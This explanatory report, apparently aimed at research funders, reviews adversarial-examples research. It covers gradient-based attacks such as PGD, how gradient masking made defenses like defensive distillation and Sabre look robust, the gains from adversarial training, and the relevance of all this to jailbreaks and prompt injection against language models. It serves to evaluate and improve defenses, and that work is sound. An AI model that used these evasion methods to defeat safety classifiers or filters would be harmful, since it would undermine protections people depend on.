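# What a decade of adversarial-examples research tells funders of language model robustness

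## What problem did the researchers set themselves, and what would count as a return?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Research on the subject has focused on image classifiers, which learn from labeled photographs to assign new ones to a fixed set of classes. Since about 2013, researchers have written thousands of papers on producing such inputs and building classifiers that withstand them, but most of the proposed defenses later failed. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face attacks too, and funders who want to make them more robust can learn from the image research.

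Two groups described the weakness in 2013, from different starting points. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied programs that detect malicious code in PDF files. These detectors score each file and raise an alarm when the score is high. A simulated attacker evaded them easily by changing a malicious file step by step in whatever direction lowered the score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The setting and its restrictions came from real security work, where someone tampering with a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

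In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network and every image they tried, a nearly invisible change could produce a wrong answer. In one set of pictures, the network labeled every altered image an ostrich. This was a puzzle about how networks generalize, because such a small change does not alter what a photograph shows, and the researchers expected a good classifier to ignore it. Networks still correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits that random noise had made hardly readable, but far smaller changes, chosen by optimization, brought accuracy to zero. Networks other than the one the changes were made for also misclassified some of the altered digits, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

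In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defenses, presents a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier recognizes with 88% confidence. After an alteration that people can barely see, the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini immediately adds that the example is no real threat. He uses it because it shows something general about how these models behave.

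### The standard task

Most later work studied images, like the cat, rather than files, like the PDF. Researchers settled on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds small color images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck. ImageNet holds larger and more varied photographs, usually in a thousand classes.

They also needed a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the usual one, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, and may change every pixel, but only slightly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, measured by a norm, which is a way of calculating the size of a change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the values of ε that most researchers now use.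 According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

Under the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), only the largest single change counts. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A digital photograph typically stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is the smallest step the file can record. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each number by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every number in the image by this much at once.

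The ℓ2 norm instead measures total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 0.5. An attacker could use it to change all 3,072 numbers in an image by a little over two steps each, or to change a single number by half its range.

Researchers chose budgets of this size on the assumption that no change within them would alter an image's correct label. This is roughly right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget to fool their best classifier, and estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. The study was small, but it implies that a perfect score on this task is not a sensible goal.

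### How an attacker finds the change

Training a neural network means reducing its loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong and small when it is right. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how small adjustments to the network's internal parameters would change the loss fastest, and then adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates the gradient with respect to the image's pixels instead, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Carlini says in his talk that "if you can train your model, you can attack your model," since both use the gradient of the loss.

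Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step. For each number in the image, the attacker checks whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it by the whole budget in that direction. They also offered an explanation of why such a small change works. Suppose a classifier adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the image has n numbers, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every number by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image even though the budget stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, the sum shifts as much as if about 96 numbers of average weight had moved across their full range. Random noise has little effect because its changes to the sum mostly cancel.

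A stronger version, called projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. After each one, the attacker recalculates the gradient and pulls any number that has gone past the budget back to the limit. PGD underlies most serious attacks on image classifiers. Its well-known weakness is that some defenses hide the direction it would follow without removing the classifier's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking, and when an attack fails because of it, the failure is not evidence that the classifier is safe.

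### The goal in one formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one expression:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and L is the loss. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes the threat model permits, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner part, "max over δ in S", is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that makes the loss on a given image as large as possible. E is the average of that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data. The outer part, "min over θ", is the defender's problem of finding parameters that make this average as small as possible.

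Ordinary training minimizes the loss on unaltered images, with no inner maximum. Adversarial training adds one by attacking each batch of training images and training on the attacked versions.

The formula is attractive because it states a goal independent of any particular attack. If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice researchers use PGD to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other attacks that rely only on gradients would not do much better, though PGD could still miss rare changes that raise the loss much more.

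### Three ways to count correct answers

Take 100 test images and a classifier that labels 92 of them correctly when nobody has altered them. Its clean accuracy is 92%. An attacker now tries every attack to hand and finds a permitted change that fools the classifier on 32 of those 92. Sixty remain, so its robust accuracy is 60%. A mathematician then examines the classifier and proves, for 40 of the 60, that no change within the budget can alter the answer. Its certified accuracy is 40%. (Some methods give the proof only with a stated high confidence, such as 99.9%.)

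No attack has succeeded on the remaining 20 images, and no proof covers them. So the true share of images on which every permitted change would fail lies between 40% and 60%. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on that share, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

For a given classifier and budget, measured robust accuracy can therefore only fall as attacks improve. Once someone finds a change that fools the classifier on an image, that image counts as a failure from then on, and better attacks can only add more failures. In a steep case described by Croce and colleagues, a classifier's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has served as a standard test since 2020, reduced the figure to 18.5%. A simple adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defense, reduced it to 7.4%. A leaderboard's top score rises only when a new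 classifier is added, and better attacks may lower that score too.

Clean accuracy, or accuracy on unaltered images, belongs with the other two measures because gains in robustness have usually reduced it. *VanillaBench* finds that the most recent robust classifiers come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy than early robust classifiers did, though the gap is "still substantial".

### Why researchers chose so artificial a task

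The simplest reason researchers studied small changes under a norm is that they could measure them. Goodfellow later explained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, that he had intended "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy" and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to the same paper, evaluation had proved hard and the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

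Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that the task had much to do with security. They looked for a real product that an attacker would want to fool with a change no person could detect, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers do not mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Norms also match human vision poorly. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a huge change when measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues then tested the strongest defense known at the time for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, against an attacker who could repaint the background but had to leave the digit legible. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. They also noted that a defense which lowers clean accuracy helps an attacker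 who submits unaltered images until one is misclassified.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, with Goodfellow again a co-author, replied in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They granted that the threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats, but argued that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Croce and colleagues state the usual version of this argument, that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

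An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier that cannot resist small changes cannot resist the wider set. This argument is sound, but it assumes that the attacker has the same knowledge and the same number of tries in both cases. A website that bans users after one forbidden upload, or has people check doubtful cases, may be tolerably secure even if its classifier fails the academic test badly. Failure on the standard task is therefore strong evidence about a model but much weaker evidence about a product built around it.

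Carlini and colleagues name two motives for this research besides security. One is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion uses, while a determined attacker may find it directly. The other is to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting such research as a contribution to machine learning instead of to security.

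### What a funder would want from the work

Two kinds of attack make the question pressing for language models. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of hidden instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user's intent.

For a philanthropic funder, the return on a grant for research on either is the useful results it causes that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Even an excellent result adds nothing to the return if a company or government agency would have paid for it in the same year. Researchers took up adversarial examples for several reasons, so a project can fail by one standard and succeed by another, and it would be a mistake to count only the defenses that survived.

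Five kinds of return are worth looking for. The most obvious is a working defense, one that still makes attacks harder after well-informed people have tried to break it, without losing more accuracy or using more computing than users will accept. The second is a guarantee, meaning a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on given inputs. It covers less than a working defense but stays valid. The third is evaluation methods, such as standard attacks, leaderboards and checklists, which show whether a defense works before anyone relies on it. These can be useful even when they show that the defense fails. The fourth is scientific understanding, which includes explanations of why models fail, such as the account of how a large number of tiny changes add up, and evidence that a line of work can only achieve so much. The fifth is trained people, researchers who learned to attack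 systems and judge safety claims by working on image classifiers and who can apply those skills to language models.

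## Why were most published defenses broken?

Three studies from 2017 to 2020 tested 32 defenses against new attacks and broke 30 of them, at least in part. Most of the broken defenses had kept attacks from finding harmful changes to the input, but those changes still existed. The two defenses that were not broken were both forms of adversarial training. All but one of the 32 protected image classifiers; the other protected speech recognition. Nicholas Carlini helped write all three studies, so they are not fully independent, but each team released its code for others to check.

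### How a defense can hide its errors

In 2016 a method called defensive distillation looked like a solution. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

A neural network calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In defensive distillation, the developer trains one network while dividing its logits by a constant, called the temperature, often set at 100. That network then labels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. The developer trains a second network of the same size on these labels, dividing its logits by the same temperature, but stops dividing them once the network is in use. Researchers hoped the more detailed labels would remove the blind spots that harmful changes to an image exploit.

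In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also withstood the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that minor changes to the attack the developers had originally used raised its success rate from 0.45% to 96.4% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image tested from both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

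The explanation is the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

A model with only two classes shows why this stops an attack. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". With two classes, softmax gives the correct one a probability of

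p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is the gap between the logits. Here the gap is 1, so p is 0.73 and 1 − p is 0.27. Now multiply both logits by 100. The gap becomes 100, and 1 − p falls to about 4 × 10^(−44).

The attacker wants to raise the loss, −ln p, and needs its gradient with respect to the pixels. That gradient equals −(1 − p) multiplied by the gradient of the gap. Enlarging the logits multiplies the gradient of the gap by 100 but divides 1 − p by about 7 × 10^42, so the gradient of the loss shrinks to almost zero. Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10^(−38), and the computer will typically round a gradient this small to zero. The attack program then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged.

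Multiplying the logits by 100 is gradient masking in its simplest form. It does not move the decision boundary, where the answer switches from cat to dog, because the two logits are equal there and stay equal when both are multiplied by 100. Every altered image that fools the original model therefore fools the new one too. An attacker can recover the old gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before calculating the loss, or can ignore the probabilities and work on the logits directly.

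Distillation also produced misleading evidence. The older attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which suggested that higher temperatures gave more protection. With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found no relation between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network. The success rate had fallen because the older attack handled large logits badly. The one-step attack still failed after the same division by the temperature, and this remained unexplained.

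### From ten detectors to thirteen tested defenses

By 2017 some researchers had turned from labeling altered images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Some methods used a second network to spot altered images, and others looked for statistical traces or blurred the image first. An attacker who knew which method was in use could evade any of the ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

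One defense gave a digit classifier an eleventh class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the eleven-class network directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than an undefended network required. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset the developers had made no claims about, the defense caught 70% of altered images but also rejected 40% of unaltered ones.

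In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine learning conferences. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, always within the threat model that the defense's developers had chosen.

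Those seven defenses disrupted the gradient in different ways. Some put a step such as rounding, where the gradient is zero or undefined, in front of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues kept that step when calculating the classifier's answer but used a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient. Other defenses added randomness, so a gradient calculated on one run might not hold for the next, and the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. Others passed the image through a long series of calculations that made the gradient extremely small or extremely large, and the attackers approximated the series or rewrote the problem to avoid it. Avoiding all these components does not guarantee a usable gradient, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in models whose every step has a gradient.

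For four of the broken defenses, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the developers reported with the accuracy under the new attacks, at the same budget.

| Defense | What it does to the image | Developers' figure | After the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
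| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image toward what a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing dismissed a stronger attack, one that covered more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". That attack reduced their classifier's accuracy to zero. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the roughly 50% achieved by adversarial training alone. Adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier less robust because the developers had trained it against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

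Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They took thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline classifier. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

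Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses. Developers had often tested their own defense with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without changing the attack to fit. Some had given the attack a loss that tracked success so poorly that even maximizing it perfectly could have missed images that fooled the classifier. Carlini was blunter in his 2020 blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writing that the defenses had mostly failed in the same way as those of 2018, even though their papers argued at length that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues claimed that the developers' tests were too weak to support the published numbers, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

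### Two defenses from 2024

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrates an attack on a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The classifier labels 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he runs the developers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rises to 100%. He then changes one character in the code so that the attack steps in the opposite direction, and accuracy falls to 5%.

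Carlini does not name the defense in the talk, but it is almost certainly Sabre, which filters an image before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense from the same conference with the same rise to 100%. The fix there is to add one minus sign, which leaves 4% accuracy.

That minus sign broke the fourth version of Sabre's code. The published paper had reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. But the developers' test in the original code replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation, and when Carlini removed the replacement, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. In the second version, the developers added a rounding step that their paper had not described. They tried to make it smooth, but a bug left its gradient pointing away from the harmful changes. With one more line of code,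 the attack reached 100% success on CIFAR-10, though on a model that Carlini had trained himself. The third version rounded without smoothing, so the gradient was zero and the defense seemed to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, restored it for the final test, and again measured 0%. The developers then dropped the rounding in the fourth version.

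Sabre's developers said that it also filtered noise out of ordinary inputs, which would explain higher accuracy under attack, and that attacks aimed specifically at Sabre were outside the scope of their paper. The paper also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn any picture solid gray. No classifier can do better than guessing on gray pictures. The developers agreed with the theory but replied, correctly, that it did not guarantee that any particular attack would find such changes. In doing so, they conceded that the harmful changes exist.

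A second defense from 2024, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, had better evidence behind it. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any very confident layer. When its developers altered a blank image until the classifier called it a cat, the result had visible cat-like features, as is often the case with robust classifiers. The defense had also held up well under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

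Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it from the developers' public code and measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

- A longer run of PGD, the standard many-step attack, reduced accuracy to 54%.
- They searched for harmful changes on a copy of the model that combined its predictions by a plain average, then used those changes on the real model. Accuracy fell to 33%.
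- Averaging the gradient over the defense's randomness brought it to about 28%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss left 11%.

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures come from 100 test images each, so they are approximate, but the drop is far too large for sampling error to explain. They do not cover the larger models, for which the developers had reported somewhat higher scores but released no code.

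The attackers also made a mistake. In an earlier version of their paper, a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defense, but anyone who relies on such results should want attacks checked as carefully as defenses.

### Are these simply the field's worst papers?

In his talk, Carlini raises the objection that an attacker can always pick an easy target, and that it would be fairer to judge a field by its best work. This is a valid criticism of the Sabre demonstration, because he presents it as a single anecdote and Sabre's flaws were unusually obvious.

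This objection applies much less to the three larger studies because of how the attackers chose their targets. The detection study tested the earliest papers on detection. Athalye and colleagues tested every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, except those with a mathematical proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had passed review at a leading conference and illustrated distinct ideas, and they reported all thirteen results. If anything, these papers should have been better than average.

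Choosing distinct ideas biases the count in another way. Adversarial training is the main approach that survived, and it has dozens of variants, but a study that picks one defense for each idea will include few of them. So 30 failures out of 32 is the failure rate for new ideas, and the rate across all papers would probably be somewhat lower.

Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field wrote "over nine thousand papers" in ten years, but most of them probably did not propose defenses. The closest thing to a check is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which used software to sort 612,495 research papers from the previous decade. It found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, so Carlini's figure is about right for the subject as a whole. Only 1,652 of those possibly proposed defenses, even though the filter was deliberately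 generous. The others include attacks, explanations and applications.

By 2025, according to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, a small fraction of the 1,652 papers they started with. The claim that most published defenses were broken is therefore well supported for new ideas that expert attackers examined, but is an extrapolation for the rest. The extrapolation is reasonable because there is little reason to think that defenses nobody examined closely were sounder than those accepted by the leading conferences. Many are also hard to examine. Carlini and colleagues narrowed the papers to 211 distinct defenses with public code, but could run the code from only 46. The others usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions.

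Carlini answers the objection by saying that the best results have barely improved since about 2020, but that point concerns adversarial training. Defenses that use other approaches have continued to be broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes "a persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

### Why reviewers kept accepting them

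Papers with visible flaws have passed review. Some of the results reported for the Sabre defense could not have come from a correct test, and a reader could see this without running any code. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a published checklist for testing defenses and a picture of the Sabre paper, pointed it to particular passages, and asked what looked wrong. It identified two of the problems, and he confirmed that it was right. Sabre's developers objected that such models make factual errors and should not judge research. But the flaws were visible in the paper, and the reviewers either missed them or did not see their importance.

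The reasons are less certain. Carlini offers three in his 2020 post, from experience and without data. First, testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people with no background in security. Second, qualified reviewers are scarce. He estimates that each leading conference receives fifty to a hundred defenses, so some will reach reviewers who are not experts in testing them. Third, authors have little reason to attack their own work, because someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result that no conference will accept. He does not accuse anyone of deliberately running weak tests.

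These incentives could fill conferences with broken defenses even if everyone were honest. Suppose ten teams each build a defense that adds no robustness. Nine test theirs well, measure a robust accuracy near zero, and drop the project. The tenth uses an attack that happens to fail against its defense, measures 60%, and submits a paper. Reviewers see only the tenth. Because a weak attack can only make a defense look better than it is, selecting papers with the highest scores tends to select those with the worst tests. We can only guess how often this happens, because abandoned defenses leave no record.

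Reviewers' tastes may add to the problem. Carlini thinks they find near-perfect robustness more attractive than a marginal gain. In his 2020 post, he complains that conferences never accept good papers that limit their claims to a narrower threat model, and that papers claiming strong results against every kind of attacker are wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers got credit for breaking defenses. Carlini and colleagues report that academics do not usually regard breaking one defense as a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once by identifying a common flaw. Researchers therefore get little credit for checking a single defense, even though readers of the paper that proposed the defense need that check most. General attacks can be highly recognized, though sometimes only after publication. In *Reflecting on “Towards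 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalls that a conference rejected his and Wagner's 2016 paper and that reviewers said it had "no real insights". Five years after publication, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini attributes this mostly to luck and timing, but the case still counts against any simple claim that the field rewarded only defenses.

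### The cost of building and the cost of breaking

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one change that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Attacking also takes much less work. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that breaking a defense from the IEEE symposium, apparently Sabre, took him "an hour or 2". He called this abnormally easy, then added that perhaps it was not so abnormal.

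In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini makes the more general claim that he can tell within two days whether an image defense works. The 2020 study gives this some support. By his account, he and three colleagues spent two months breaking thirteen defenses, or about one every five days. That is slower than the pace he claims, but the team was also documenting its reasoning for others to learn from. His claim is more convincing for defenses that fail, since someone may later find a better attack against one that survives the two days.

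The two-day figure is also for an expert. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that, as of about a year before the interview, papers he had co-written had probably broken more image defenses than all other papers combined. He recognizes most new defenses as examples of failures he has seen before. But less experienced people can break some defenses too. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field still published defenses that "are broken by undergrads".

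A shortage of experts would matter much less if software could do the same work. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, to measure how close AI agents had come by March 2025. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent that did best on the real code broke 21% of those defenses and 54% of the simplified ones. Another agent broke 13% of the real ones and 75% of the simplified ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't definitively break a defense, since they may have run the defense with poor settings.

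These scores come from models more than a year and a half old, so they probably understate what current agents can do. An agent that reads the paper and the code can adapt its attack to the defense, and even the 2025 agents managed this for about one real defense in five. This bears on a 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own, which was a reasonable view of fixed attack programs.

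## How much robustness did adversarial training deliver?

Adversarial training is the main approach that has survived expert attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2017 to 75% in 2024. Classifiers trained this way still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers, and they lose much of their robustness when the attacker can make a different kind of change.

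### One step of training

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, one batch at a time. For each batch, the training program first shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget, then takes seven steps of PGD, each moving every value by 2/255. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.

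For example, the random start might move a red value from 120 to 125. If higher values keep raising the loss, the next two moves take it to 127 and then 129, which the program cuts back to the limit of 128. Seven moves of two are almost enough to cross the permitted range. The random start differs each time the same photograph comes up, so the network trains on many altered versions of it.

Training on attacked images might not work, because once the parameters change, the alteration that was worst for the old network may not be worst for the new one. Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the attack has found the true maximum of the loss, a small change to the parameters that lowers the loss on the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because the network is not smooth and PGD finds only approximate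 maxima. But the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

The attack takes most of the compute in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this compute in forward passes, or single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training update takes about three: one to compute the network's output and the equivalent of two to calculate the gradient for every parameter. Each attack step takes about two, because it needs a gradient only for the image. Recent record holders typically use ten attack steps, which take 20 passes, and run the network once more on the unaltered image. They also use a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the attacked and unaltered images and takes another six passes. The total is 27, nine times an ordinary update. By the same count, the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues takes between five and six times as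 much compute as ordinary training.

Training with a single attack step would take much less computation, but the simplest version fails. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on one-step attacks learned to handle those alterations but had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same failure in a network that classified 85% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack. Its repaired version of one-step training reached 42.4%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives 44.4% for another repaired version, on a small network. Researchers can now match the robust accuracy of 2017 with a fraction of the computation, but the highest scores still come from training with many attack steps.

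### The record from 2017 to 2024

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and called it "still far from satisfactory". Their result has held up well under AutoAttack, a stronger test that did not exist when they published. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed their method at 44.0% under AutoAttack. Other defenses on the list scored close to zero.

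The table shows how the best AutoAttack score rose. The figures up to 2020 come from RobustBench, the next two from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the last from *VanillaBench*. The best scores in 2021 and 2022 were between the 2020 and 2023 figures.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Gain in points | What drove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | – | Training on PGD attacks |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 | The TRADES loss and extra unlabeled images |
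| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 | A larger network, again with extra images |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 5.2 | Millions of synthetic images and a modified architecture |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 | More synthetic images and a better balance between network size and data |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 1.6 | MeanSparse, a change made to a network after training |

TRADES was the largest improvement in method. It scored 53.1%, a gain of nine points, with the same architecture that Mądry and colleagues used and no extra data. Most of the later gains came from more data and larger networks. In 2020, the largest network on the leaderboard scored 65.9% with extra images and 57.1% without them, so the images added almost nine points.

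CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers soon turned to image generators for more. By 2023 they were training on as many as 50 million synthetic images, which took the record to 70.7%. Changing the architecture added the last 0.4 points that year.

MeanSparse, by contrast, suppresses small variations in the values inside a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Its developers applied it to the architecture Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best classifier. Many earlier additions of this kind turned out to mask gradients, so its extra 1.6 points are less certain than gains from training.

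The record rose by 21.8 points in the three years to 2020, or 7.3 a year, and by 9.4 points in the four years to 2024, or 2.4 a year. Progress slowed to about a third of its earlier pace, though Carlini's remark that the best results have barely improved since about 2020 slightly overstates the slowdown.

### Would more computing solve the problem?

If data and size drove most of the gains, researchers might be able to finish the job by spending more. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how performance changes with the resources used. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality. In its basic form, their formula for the loss under attack is

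L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. A, B, α and β are constants that they estimated from the results. They also let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, which allowed them to estimate what perfect synthetic images would achieve.

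The formula accurately predicted results on two sets of images that had not been used to fit it. It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. With the same computing, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, did about one point better. A larger run, on 500 million images, set the 2024 record of 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

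Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect data. They estimated that people would score about the same on the attacked images, and that a network would need roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or elementary calculations, to match them. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Their record classifier used a little over 10^21 FLOPs, so matching people would take between a hundred million and a billion times as many. They concluded that further progress needs better training methods and architectures.

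The exact numbers are uncertain because the fit covers only one family of networks and one training recipe, and a forecast across eight or nine powers of ten can be badly wrong. The finding that returns were already diminishing within the tested range is more reliable.

### Why the ceiling might be 90%

A limit below 100% could be a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. Three members of the research team labeled these images and got about 64% right on average. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit.

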